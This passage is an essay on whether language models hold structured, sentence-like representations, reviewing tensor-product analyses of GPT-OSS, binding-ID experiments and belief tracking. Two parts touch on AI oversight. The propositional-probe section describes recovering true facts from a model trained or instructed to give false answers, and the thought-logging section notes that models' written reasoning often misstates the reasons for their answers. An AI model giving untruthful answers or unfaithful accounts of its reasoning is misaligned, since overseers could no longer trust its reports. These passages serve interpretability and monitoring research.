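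Researchers have proposed several related schemes, known together as vector symbolic architectures. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from 1991, add up groups of numbers in the tensor product's grid so that the result is no longer than the original vectors, but the parts recovered from it are somewhat noisy. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major schemes of this kind are equivalent to taking a tensor product and then applying a suitable linear transformation.

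### Are the parts really there?

John's vector, (2, 1), does not appear as a row or column of the grid for "John loves Mary", and no number in the grid comes from John alone. The 3 in the corner, for example, is 2 from John plus 1 from Mary.

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argued that Smolensky's solution does not work. According to Aydede, they were willing to grant that tensor products have constituents "in an extended sense", but accused Smolensky of confusing a representation that has structure with one that only represents structure. Their deeper worry was that parts that are only recoverable from a representation can't affect what the network does next.

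In the small example, changing the sign of both numbers in the grid's second column turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". The same operation reverses any other pair of names, because it turns the subject vector into the object vector and vice versa. It depends on the structure of the sentence, but it works without recovering John or Mary from the grid.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, reported that a network learned an operation of this kind, using sentences like "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John". With five choices for each of the three words, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. Chalmers first trained a network, based on a design by Jordan Pollack, to pass the parts of a sentence through a layer of 13 units and then reproduce them. The activity of those units served as a compressed code for the sentence, and the network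 could decode all 250 sentences.

A second network then learned to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the 50 active sentences left out of training. All 50 results decoded to the correct passive sentence, and a test in the opposite direction went equally well. A network that had only memorised the pairs would have failed on new ones. The sentences were very simple, and Chalmers acknowledged that people don't need to see more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive. But the experiment was meant to show only that such processing is possible, which a single example can do.

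Fodor and McLaughlin also repeated the objection that the design of networks allows unsystematic minds as readily as systematic ones. One could wire a network to link its ability to represent *a*R*b* with its ability to represent *b*R*a*, but one could just as easily link it with the ability to represent "the last of the Mohicans".

Chalmers replied that the same is true of the brain. A differently wired brain might not be systematic either, and nobody concludes that the systematicity of human thought is an accident. On this view, a full explanation must identify a property that makes any network that has it systematic, and explain why normal development leads to that property. Chalmers thought connectionists had done the first but not the second.

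The dispute continued for years. Niklasson and van Gelder wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* that they knew of no major defender of the classical view who had conceded in print that a network had met the challenge. When Smolensky announced that the problem was solved in principle, Fodor replied with *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued): Why Smolensky's Solution Still Doesn't Work* (1997).

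### Two verdicts on the same networks

Tim van Gelder and Murat Aydede both thought that a vector could have constituents without literally containing them, but they drew opposite conclusions about the language of thought. Van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality. In the concatenative kind, the parts stand side by side in the whole, as words do in a printed sentence. In the functional kind, there are reliable ways to build the whole from its parts and to get the parts back. Van Gelder held that the language of thought hypothesis requires the concatenative kind, so networks that have only the functional kind are a real alternative to it.

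Aydede argued that placing symbols side by side is only one way to write a language down. Logicians can define a system of sentences without choosing any notation. The definition requires basic sentences and operations that form more complex ones, such as "not A" or "A and B". Different parts must give different results, and some procedure must recover the parts from the result. Writing "A & B" from left to right meets these conditions, but so could many other physical arrangements. If a network's vectors meet them, and its operations respond to the structure, Aydede counts it as having a language of thought. He argues that such a network would support the language of thought hypothesis rather than refute it, but he does not claim that any existing network fully succeeds.

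Aydede's view fits the reasons people give for believing in inner sentences. The argument from systematicity requires thoughts to share parts that affect what happens next, whether those parts are side by side or mixed together. The disagreement over the name has little scientific importance, though. Both philosophers would want to know whether a network has recoverable parts and uses them when nobody designed it to.

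### Fitting the equation to a trained network

Smolensky worked out tensor products as a design for networks, but raised the possibility in 1990 that networks might learn to use them without being designed to. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, tested this in August 2026 with a method called DISCOVER. Once the researchers have chosen the fillers, such as words, and the roles in an input, DISCOVER predicts the network's vector for that input as

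W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is the vector for a filler, each r is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. A word has the same f wherever it occurs. W and b resize, stretch, rotate and shift the sum. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring the predictions as close as possible to the network's own vectors.

The researchers then replaced the network's own vector with the predicted one and ran the rest of the network. The prediction counted as a success only if the entire output was correct. DISCOVER must therefore pass a stricter test than a probe, which can succeed by finding a little information in a vector and ignoring everything else.

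The equation is also too rigid to fit any network. Suppose a network represents lists of letters by each letter's place from the left. Subtracting its vector for Q S from its vector for Q M Z, then adding its vector for V S, must give its vector for V M Z. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists would not have this property, so a good fit is more informative than one obtained with the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues, which could match an algorithm to a network that had learned nothing.

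The first tests used small networks that copied lists of up to six letters, reversed them, or interleaved them by taking letters alternately from the start and the end. The researchers tried five sets of roles, which they call role schemes.

| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | 6 |
| Right to left | third from last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | one letter before it, two after | 21 |
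| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

They trained four types of network, including simple feedforward networks, recurrent networks, which read one letter at a time, and transformers. One transformer had to pack the whole list into a single vector, so that they could see how it combined several letters. With bidirectional roles, the equation could replace the vectors almost perfectly in every case. The lowest average was 97.3 per cent, for the single-vector transformer when it reversed lists, and all the others were above 99 per cent.

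Roles counted from the right generally suited networks that reversed lists, and roles counted from the left suited those that copied them. The neighbour scheme did worse than the bidirectional one everywhere, although it had 35 times as many roles, so having more numbers to adjust does not by itself explain DISCOVER's success. The bag-of-words scheme, which ignores order, did badly in all these cases, but it worked fairly well for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order makes no difference. Networks apparently learn to represent structure when their task requires it.

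Several kinds of network, starting from random connections, learned to bind fillers to roles through ordinary training, which supplies some of what Chalmers found missing. But a list of letters is not true or false, so this kind of binding is not enough to make a sentence-analogue.

### Seven language models at the full stop

A language model has a vector for every word or part of a word at every layer, so the researchers had to choose where to look for a whole sentence. They chose the full stop because these models process text from left to right, and the full stop is the first place where information about the entire sentence is available. The researchers studied seven models with downloadable weights, from the old GPT-2-XL to Google's Gemma-3-27b.

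To check that the full stop's vector described the sentence, the researchers trained a separate decoder to reproduce the sentence from that vector alone. It always succeeded with simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually reproduced more than 85 per cent of lists of nouns and more than half of complex sentences, even though a single wrong word counted as a failure. When the researchers replaced the real vectors with tensor products, the decoder still reproduced every simple sentence and did about as well as before on lists.

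For complex sentences, they compared bidirectional roles with grammatical ones, such as "adjective describing the subject of the main clause". The grammatical roles should have fitted better if the full stop's vector contained something like a grammatical tree, but they fitted much worse. The researchers suspected that their decoder was responsible, because it had learned to write out words in order. They trained new decoders to produce grammatical trees instead, but the bidirectional roles still fitted better. At the full stop, these models seem to store a sentence mainly as a sequence of words.

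Such a sequence has much less structure than a sentence of Mentalese. These tests also don't show that the language models use the structure at the full stop, because the researchers added the decoder that read it. The structure could be present but unused, like the locust's code for wing position.

### Replacing what GPT-OSS holds

To find out whether a language model uses such structure, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks. The tasks were doing arithmetic, solving syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, putting sentences into the passive, changing the past tense to the present, and turning statements into yes-or-no questions. For each task, they replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of the input with tensor products, at every position and in all 25 layers, so the model had to produce its answer from these.

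The researchers tested whether each vector represents only its own word or every earlier word as well. They also compared roles based on word order with roles designed for each task, such as "second letter in the list called x". The best scheme in all six tasks used task-specific roles and included the earlier words. Under this scheme, the vector at "poet" in "The spy helped the poet" would contain all five words, and the role of "spy" there would be "subject noun, at the position of the object noun". The researchers included both the word's position and the vector's position because one word may affect different words differently. An adjective describing the subject, for example, should matter more to the subject than to the object.

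With this scheme, the model did nearly as well as with its own vectors. The largest drop in average accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The model's original accuracy ranged from 76 per cent on syllogisms to above 96 per cent on four of the tasks.

The successful scheme had more roles than its closest rival in five of the tasks, which might have given it an advantage. But it also did better on syllogisms, where it had fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956). A more serious concern is that roles based on word order did almost as well as grammatical ones in the three language tasks. The overall fit is therefore weak evidence that the model represents grammatical structure in particular.

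### Changing one word or one role

A tensor product representation is a sum of bound parts, so an investigator can replace one part without changing the others. To change the third letter of a list from Z to U, she subtracts the predicted contribution of Z in third place from the network's vector and adds that of U in third place. This changes every number in the vector by a small, specific amount. If the network's vectors are organised as the equation predicts, the network should then behave as if it had read U.

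Such edits on GPT-OSS succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time, averaged over 31 kinds of edit with 100 examples of each. The table gives some of the results.

| Edit | Intended effect achieved |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a sum | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Change a letter in a Python list | 99% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Change which function the program calls | 95% |
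| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

In one example of the first kind, the model read −2 + 3 × −4, whose answer is −14. The edit replaced the 3 with an 8, which should change the answer to −34. Moving a relative clause is a more demanding test. In some examples, the model also had to change the verb inside the clause from singular to plural to agree with the noun the clause now modified.

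The researchers also tried changing only the vector at the edited word, leaving its traces in later vectors. This worked almost as well as changing them all when replacing a word, but much less well when moving one. The model seems to store a word's identity mostly in one vector and information about structure across several. Someone who recorded only the vector at "spy" could therefore identify the word but miss much of the evidence about who did what.

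A further experiment tested whether the model tracked only word positions. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian shifts the word from fifth place to eighth. The same move in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" shifts it between the same places, but the grammatical change is different. The librarian is the object of the verb in the first sentence and part of a phrase describing the tutor in the second. If the model tracked only positions, an edit calculated for one sentence should work in the other.

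In sentences with prepositional phrases like these, edits meant for the same grammatical structure worked at least 94 per cent of the time, while edits meant for the other structure worked at most 7 per cent of the time. The difference was less clear for relative clauses, where edits meant for the other structure sometimes worked more than half the time, and once 61 per cent of the time. So GPT-OSS represents grammatical positions, but in some constructions these overlap considerably with positions in the word order.

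### Pairs that DISCOVER had not seen

A network with separate vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" could in principle produce all these results. DISCOVER is supposed to find one vector for cats and one for each role, but if its vectors are long enough, it can in effect learn a separate entry for every pair. It would then fit the network well without finding any reusable parts.

To rule this out, the researchers withheld some pairs when they trained DISCOVER. For example, the training data might include C in every place except third. DISCOVER should then be able to predict the vector for C in third place from what it has learned about C and about third place if the network combines letters and places by a general rule, but not if the network has an unrelated vector for each pair.

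The researchers compared the results with a generous guessing baseline, which assumes that the guesser knows which letters are missing from a list but not their order. Three missing letters can be arranged in six ways, so a guess for a list with three unseen pairs would be right one time in six. With *n* unseen pairs, the chance is 1/*n*!. The researchers also tested DISCOVER on two artificial encoders whose workings they knew. It predicted the unseen pairs for the encoder that used tensor products but failed for the one that used a random vector for each pair.

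DISCOVER did well above chance for all the trained networks except GPT-OSS doing arithmetic and the standard transformer that interleaved letters. In many cases, though, its success depended on an additional penalty for using more dimensions than it needed. In preliminary tests on the full stops of three language models, accuracy on inputs with five unseen pairs was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. The result still stands, because a penalty on DISCOVER can't put a regular pattern into vectors that another network has already produced. But the difference shows that a model can have reusable parts that a slightly different analysis would miss.

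This is the study's strongest evidence for word-analogues. Linear features, such as those of sparse autoencoders, can recur in many contexts, but predicting the vector for a word in a role works for pairings that were not in the data used to fit the analysis only if the word and the role make separate, regular contributions.

### How much the researchers supplied

To assign roles for GPT-OSS, the researchers wrote a parsing program for each task that identified each word's role, such as an adjective describing the object. The equation then encoded the result as a vector. The model's success with these vectors shows that it can use a grammatical analysis in this form, but the researchers' programs produced that analysis. Soulos and colleagues showed in 2020 that a version of DISCOVER can learn its own roles. McCoy and colleagues chose not to use that version because they wanted to study how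 networks represent structure, separately from which structure they represent.

A set of roles can fit well even if it includes distinctions the network doesn't make. For example, bidirectional roles would perfectly fit a network that counts only from the left, because the count from the right could have no effect in the equation. A good fit also doesn't show whether a network uses tensor products themselves or one of the related schemes. McCoy and colleagues accept this because their claim is about what the schemes have in common, which is multiplying fillers by roles and adding up the results.

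The study also leaves open how a network produces these vectors and how its later layers read them. Most networks have no component that calculates a tensor product, and McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. In the abstract for a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Raphaël Millière suggests that transformers perform a "fuzzy" kind of variable binding through attention, which lets the vector for one word take in information from others. Such an account would help identify the reader that Dennett required. The edits show that this reader must exist but do not describe it.

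Finally, a short program could do all the tasks in the study perfectly. Ordinary language depends heavily on likelihood, idiom and context, and nobody has written a program that handles it as well as a language model does. The vectors a model uses to understand a joke or a hint might have much less of this structure.

### Approximate symbols

Researchers have traditionally taken one of two positions on how neural networks relate to symbols. Eliminativists expect network theories to replace symbolic ones, and treat symbols as at best a rough description of what a network does. Implementationists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can do what a symbol system does only by being one at a higher level of description. McCoy and colleagues reject both positions in favour of limitivism, which Smolensky proposed in 1988. It holds that networks get closer to being symbol systems as conditions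 approach some ideal, such as unlimited training, unlimited size or no noise, but that real networks only approximate them.

The first of their two main arguments is that about a tenth of the edits to GPT-OSS failed, which should not happen in a perfect symbol system. But an edit could fail even in a network with perfect symbols if the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or DISCOVER estimated a vector poorly.

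The second argument comes from the decoders that reproduced complex sentences from the full stop. Although they had trained only on the real vectors, they often did much better with DISCOVER's. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy rose from 71 to 96 per cent. McCoy and colleagues suppose that the real vectors have the structure imperfectly, that the decoder learned to rely on it, and that DISCOVER's equation produces a cleaner version. This is a better argument, because an error by the researchers would be expected to make the decoder worse.

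However, a language model's vector at a full stop records the sentence and also has to help the model predict what comes next, so it may contain information that confuses the decoder and that DISCOVER leaves out. In that case, the real vector might contain good symbols along with a lot of other material. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to find out what the equation doesn't capture in the vector and whether the model uses it.

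Fodor could also reply that every physical symbol system is approximate. A computer's voltages vary too, but its circuits ignore the variation. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a network ignores its departures from the ideal or uses them. McCoy and colleagues suspect that it uses them, and that they may help it combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of language, but their study did not test this.

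The results count more against eliminativism. A description in terms of fillers and roles predicted how GPT-OSS would respond to dozens of kinds of internal change, which is more than one would expect of a loose summary. This doesn't show that symbols must be built in from the start, since nobody built them into these networks. But the language models learned from far more language than any child hears, and learning from as little as a child hears might still require built-in symbols.

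### Shared parts without new combinations

A system with reusable parts should be able to combine them in new ways, as people do when they understand "purple walrus" the first time they hear it. But since the 1990s, researchers have repeatedly found that neural networks are bad at handling new combinations. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into descriptions of their meaning. Networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object.

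This is compatible with DISCOVER's success on unseen pairs, because McCoy and colleagues withheld those pairs from DISCOVER, not from the networks it was analysing. The language models had presumably read "poet" as both subject and object many times before the experiment. The test shows that a network's vectors for familiar combinations follow a regular pattern, but it doesn't show that the network can extend the pattern to combinations it has not encountered.

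McCoy and colleagues illustrate the difference with word2vec, a 2013 system that assigns one vector to each word. Researchers reported that subtracting its vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding its vector for "woman" gives a result close to its vector for "queen". Later work questioned how well this holds, but even if it does, word2vec is only a table with a separate entry for each word, and nothing in its design makes the entries follow a pattern. Training produced the pattern by adjusting each entry to fit the texts in which the word occurred. If "queen" had never appeared in those texts, its entry would not have been adjusted, and the result would not be close to it.

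A larger network might similarly learn well-organised vectors for every combination in its training data without learning a procedure that produces them for new combinations. Its representations would then have shared parts, but its abilities would be systematic only for the combinations it was trained on. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn feared, since the systematicity would depend on the training data and not on how the network works.

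For now this is only a possible explanation. One could test it by training a network on data where "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, fitting DISCOVER to the network's other vectors, and predicting its vector for "hedgehog" as an object. If the network's actual vector is far from the prediction, and substituting the predicted one corrects its mistakes, then the network can read a vector for the new combination but can't produce one. If the mistakes continue, the part of the network that reads the vector is also at fault.

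## Finding whole propositions in a language model

A sentence-analogue has to be true or false, but activity that only represents Alice and Paris is neither. The same activity could occur whether Alice lives in Paris, has just left or has never been there. If a passage also mentions Bob and Bangkok, a language model needs a way to link each person to the right city. When the people are invented, the model can't have learned these links in training, so it must create them in its activity as it processes the passage.

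### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short passages about two people, saying for example that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. They then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model marks each item with a tag they call a binding ID. Alice and France get matching tags, and so do Bob and Thailand. To answer the question, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

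On this account, the model adds the tag to the vector for the word:

vector for a person = f(person) + b(k)

vector for a country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is the number of the pair, so Alice has the tag b(1) and France has c(1). The two tags can be different vectors as long as the model matches them. Addition is enough, without a tensor product, because each word keeps its own vector.

Feng and Steinhardt used averaging to find the difference between two tags, since a tag can't be observed by itself. In many passages, they subtracted the first person's vector from the second person's, then averaged the results. The names varied, so their contributions cancelled out and left b(2) − b(1). Adding this difference to Alice's vector and subtracting it from Bob's swaps their tags without changing their names. The table shows how often the answers of LLaMA-30b, an early open model from Meta, still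 matched the passage.

| Change to the activity | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Make both changes with random vectors of the same size | 97% | 100% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok. Swapping both sets restored the original answers, which suggests that the swaps had not simply damaged the vectors.

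The same tags also work for different subject matter. In passages about three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with tags from other tasks. The model was right 88 per cent of the time with tags from the same task, 80 per cent with tags from a task about fruits, and 71 per cent with tags from a task about coloured shapes, but only 47 per cent with tags from a task with short biographies. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Every sufficiently large model in the two families they studied used tags, and the larger models used them more reliably. But in one question-answering task, Feng and Steinhardt found a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

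Mixtures of two tags also worked as tags if they were far enough from the others, so the tags are not a fixed set of symbols. The model confused tags that were close together. A matching pair of tags indicates that Alice goes with France, but not whether she lives there, comes from there or has written a book about it, so something else in the model has to represent "lives in".

### Three ways to find the answer

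Feng and Steinhardt found that moving the vectors to different places in the text hardly affected the answers, so a tag does not just record where a word is. It may instead record the order of the pairs, with one tag for the first pair and another for the second. Several later studies concluded that models find an answer by its place in that order, but most of the evidence came from passages with only two or three pairs.

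Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and found two more mechanisms. Suppose a model is given a text in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, followed by a question about what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the vector at the end of the second text into the model's run on the first. The model's answer then depends on what information the copied vector carries.

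| Mechanism | What the copied vector carries | Answer | When the mechanism fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair" | jam | In the middle of a long list |
| Lexical | "Whatever goes with Ann" | ale | When the answer comes before the word in the question |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie | When the item is not in the text |

The lexical mechanism fails in some cases because these models read from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the model computes its vector for "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so that vector can't contain anything about tea. When asked who loves tea, the model can't search for a name with "tea" attached. It must first use "tea" to get a pointer to "Tim", then use that pointer to retrieve the name.

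A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie". To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text never mentioned. When they copied the vector from the layer just before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to in the first text. The model did answer "cod" when they copied the vector from the next layer, so by then the vector contained the answer itself.

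In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answers of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, only near the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for about 20 per cent of them, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The model then relied more on the lexical mechanism if the answer came last in its clause, and on pointers if it came first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the mixture with a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

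score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

The letters *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, with a width σ that depends on *p*, so the positional mechanism also gives some weight to groups near *p*. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each add weight to only one group. The weights w₂ and w₃ vary with the place in the list.

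The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for agreement with the model's probabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement. A version that used only position, treating it as a signal for exactly one group, scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability. Leaving out the lexical term reduced the score to 0.75 when the answer came last in its clause, and leaving out the pointer reduced it to 0.69 when the answer came first.

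The researchers found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It also held when they put irrelevant sentences between the groups, but with about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of padding, the lexical mechanism was weaker and positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

These models retrieve items at the beginning and end of a list more reliably than those in the middle, whereas an ordinary computer program retrieves every item in a table equally reliably. This suggests that the models lack a single general rule for retrieving which things go together. However, people also remember the beginning and end of a list best, so the unevenness doesn't show that models are less language-like inside than people are.

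### Tracking what a character believes

A belief report such as "Bob believes the bottle contains beer" puts one proposition inside another. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how models handle such reports. In the stories it uses, two characters in a restaurant each fill an opaque container with a different drink. The researchers then asked the model what one character believes is in one of the containers. If the character never saw what went into it, the correct answer is "unknown".

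Prakash and colleagues concluded that Llama-3-70B gives each character, container and drink in a story an order number. At the word for each drink, it stores that drink's number with the numbers of the matching character and container. When a question mentions a character and a container, the model first uses their numbers to look back for the drink's number, then uses that number in a second search to retrieve the drink itself.

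The best evidence comes from an experiment with 80 pairs of stories. The first story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. The second reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, and its correct answer is tea. When the researchers copied the last word's vector from the second run into the first at any layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story. The vector from those layers must have carried something like "the first drink", which is beer in the first story.

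Some stories add that one character can see what the other does. The model then seems to create another tag, with one copy at the sentence about seeing and another at the question. The researchers changed this tag to fit a story in which the character can see. Between layers 24 and 31, changing only one copy had no effect, presumably because the copies no longer matched. When the researchers changed both, the model named the drink instead of answering "unknown". Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what information the tag retrieves.

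They studied only stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results do not explain its mistakes. Order numbers might also work less well with many characters, because position becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists. In the mechanism they describe, the record of what Bob believes about his own container is the same as the record of what he put into it, and only the question mentions belief.

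These models seem to store labelled parts and combine them when a question requires it. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is because a model processing a story has no information about which questions will follow. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) supports this view with passages about objects in seven boxes. Probes could not reliably recover the contents of all the boxes from Llama-3.1-70B's vector at the final token, which suggests that the vector does not contain a complete description of the situation.

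### Assembling statements from decoded words

An investigator can assemble the parts of a proposition herself. Early attempts tested for each possible statement separately. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) wrote out the possible states of each beaker in a series and used a probe to find the one that best fitted the model's activity. This method is practical only for worlds with very few possible states.

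Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, avoided this by decoding words first. They used passages about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. Four probes detect names, countries, jobs and foods in the activity of Tulu-2-13b, a model based on Meta's Llama 2. For each country, job or food detected, the method picks the person whose tag matches best. If "Laos" matches "Alice" better than it matches "Bob", the output is LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

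To compare tags, the researchers had to find the part of the model's activity that holds them. They took two people and two countries and moved the tags to the midpoint between them, so the model could only guess who lived where. Then they looked for pairs of small changes, one to a person's vector and one to a country's, that made the model answer correctly again. The 50 most effective directions, out of 5,120, were enough to match people with countries. With 50 random directions instead, the probes never produced a completely correct list.

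Feng and colleagues fitted the probes using only simple English sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They compared the statements decoded by the probes with the answers the model gave when asked directly. Each score below is the number of correct statements decoded, divided by the number of distinct statements in the correct and decoded lists combined. For example, if the probes decode five of six correct statements and one incorrect statement, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71.

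| Test | Questioning the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| English stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| English stories, with the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, with the same instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, after training to give wrong answers in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

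The instruction to answer the opposite spoiled the model's answers but barely affected the probes. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a person who follows such an instruction also has to keep track of the truth. The result in the last row is more impressive, because the researchers had changed the model itself through training and its answers no longer contained any correct statements. Still, the probes recovered the complete list for only 9 per cent of those stories, compared with 26 per cent before the training.

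In another test, the passages specified the gender of people in jobs such as nurse and chief executive. The model's answers were less accurate when the passage went against the stereotype. The probes' accuracy also fell, but by much less. Some of the bias therefore seems to affect how the model links people to their properties, causing it to misrepresent the passage, and some affects only its answers.

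However, the probes decode only part of each statement. The researchers supply "lives in" themselves, which works because in these passages a country is always where someone lives. If a passage said that Alice had left Laos, or did not live there, the method could at best link her to Laos. The comparison of tags was also unreliable when a passage mentioned three people. So the experiment is good evidence that the model links the right words, but much weaker evidence that it contains complete statements.

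### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should aim to find a system's propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, as well as its concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in an AI system, it might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to a proposition, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

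Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system that would take a full description of an AI system's workings and produce a running list of its attitudes. In a chess example, the log records that the system has the goal of winning, gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes the move. Each entry needs a proposition and an attitude, and often a degree of confidence. A better log would also include the system's reasons by linking earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped produce.

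A log has the same storage problem as Dennett's brain writing, because no list could include every belief that follows from the others. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, the most important ones, or those that match a search.

Existing methods each provide part of what a log needs. Sparse autoencoders find many concepts without researchers having to specify them in advance. One for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for just over half of London's boroughs. But a list of active features doesn't show how they combine, and there can't be a separate feature for every proposition. Probes can test for propositions, but researchers must usually choose the propositions beforehand and know whether they are true in the training examples. Probes are also hard to extend to goals. The reasoning a model writes before answering is already in sentences, but it is often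 incomplete or gives the wrong reasons for the answer. Chalmers suggests combining autoencoders with probes for tags, and expects the whole project to take decades.

One of Chalmers's examples is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. They used probes to detect from its activity which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activity for one square from black to white, the network made moves that suited the changed board. Chalmers takes this as good evidence that the network represents a proposition about that square.

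None of this requires a language of thought. A network could represent that square e4 is black with a pattern that has no separate parts for "e4" and "black". Chalmers explicitly allows attitudes in systems without inner sentences, and even suggests that a thermostat has a goal in a broad sense. Even a perfect log of what a system represents would therefore not show that its representations have a syntax. The experiments with tags provide more direct evidence about syntax, because they change how the parts are combined without changing the parts themselves.

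### Do inferences follow the structure?

A system might have structured representations that play no part in its reasoning. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb and colleagues discuss a theory of inference by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum that excludes such cases. On this theory, a step from one thought to another is an inference only if both thoughts have constituents and a rule built into the system applies to them because of how those constituents are arranged. That rule must be solely responsible for the step. Someone who always thinks that it will rain after thinking that the match is today, purely by association, has not made an inference.

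A rule such as "if *x* is F, then *x* is G" also requires variable binding, which means *x* can stand for anything but must stand for the same thing in both places. Gottlieb and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan as evidence that transformers don't bind variables. They also cite a 2024 paper by McCoy and others on the limits of language models' compositionality, and Klein's argument that the models represent structure without having structured representations. If this evidence is right, the models make no inferences in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense.

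Research from 2025 makes the general claim about variable binding hard to maintain. Prakash and colleagues report that Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer on symbolic programs and saw variable binding develop in three phases, from shallow shortcuts to a fully systematic mechanism. In their own experiments, Prakash and colleagues found that a large language model stores an order number and later uses it to retrieve whichever drink has that place in the story. The order number and the drink are related much like a variable and its value.

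Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results are less favourable to a built-in rule. Mistakes in the middle of a list don't settle the question, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow a system to have a rule that it often fails to follow. But the formula that best predicts the model's behaviour adds up three signals of varying strength, rather than describing one rule with occasional interference.

Retrieving an item is also different from drawing a conclusion. To name Alice's city, the model has to combine what it has read, that she lives in the capital of France, with what it learned in training, that this capital is Paris. Swapping the tags shows that the choice of country depends on how the model has linked the words. But the step from France to Paris could still be an association, and Gottlieb and colleagues use a link between those two ideas as an example of one. A better test would use an argument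 with invented terms, such as "all blickets are daxes, and Tom is a blicket", and swap the tags in its premises. If the conclusions changed to match the new premises, whatever the terms, the model would be responding to the form of the argument. The closest result so far is that GPT-OSS succeeded at syllogisms with tensor products in place of its own vectors.

Gottlieb and colleagues base their main argument on how people change a model's behaviour. If a food has made someone sick, telling them the food wasn't to blame won't stop its smell from making them feel ill. The association fades when the smell and the sickness stop occurring together, which they compare to further training on text. It also fades when something pleasant accompanies the smell, which they compare to training on human ratings.

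Chatting with a model looks more like giving it reasons. They reply that a reason can influence a thinker only if the thinker believes it, that a model's beliefs would be in its weights, and that chatting doesn't change the weights. They conclude that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association.

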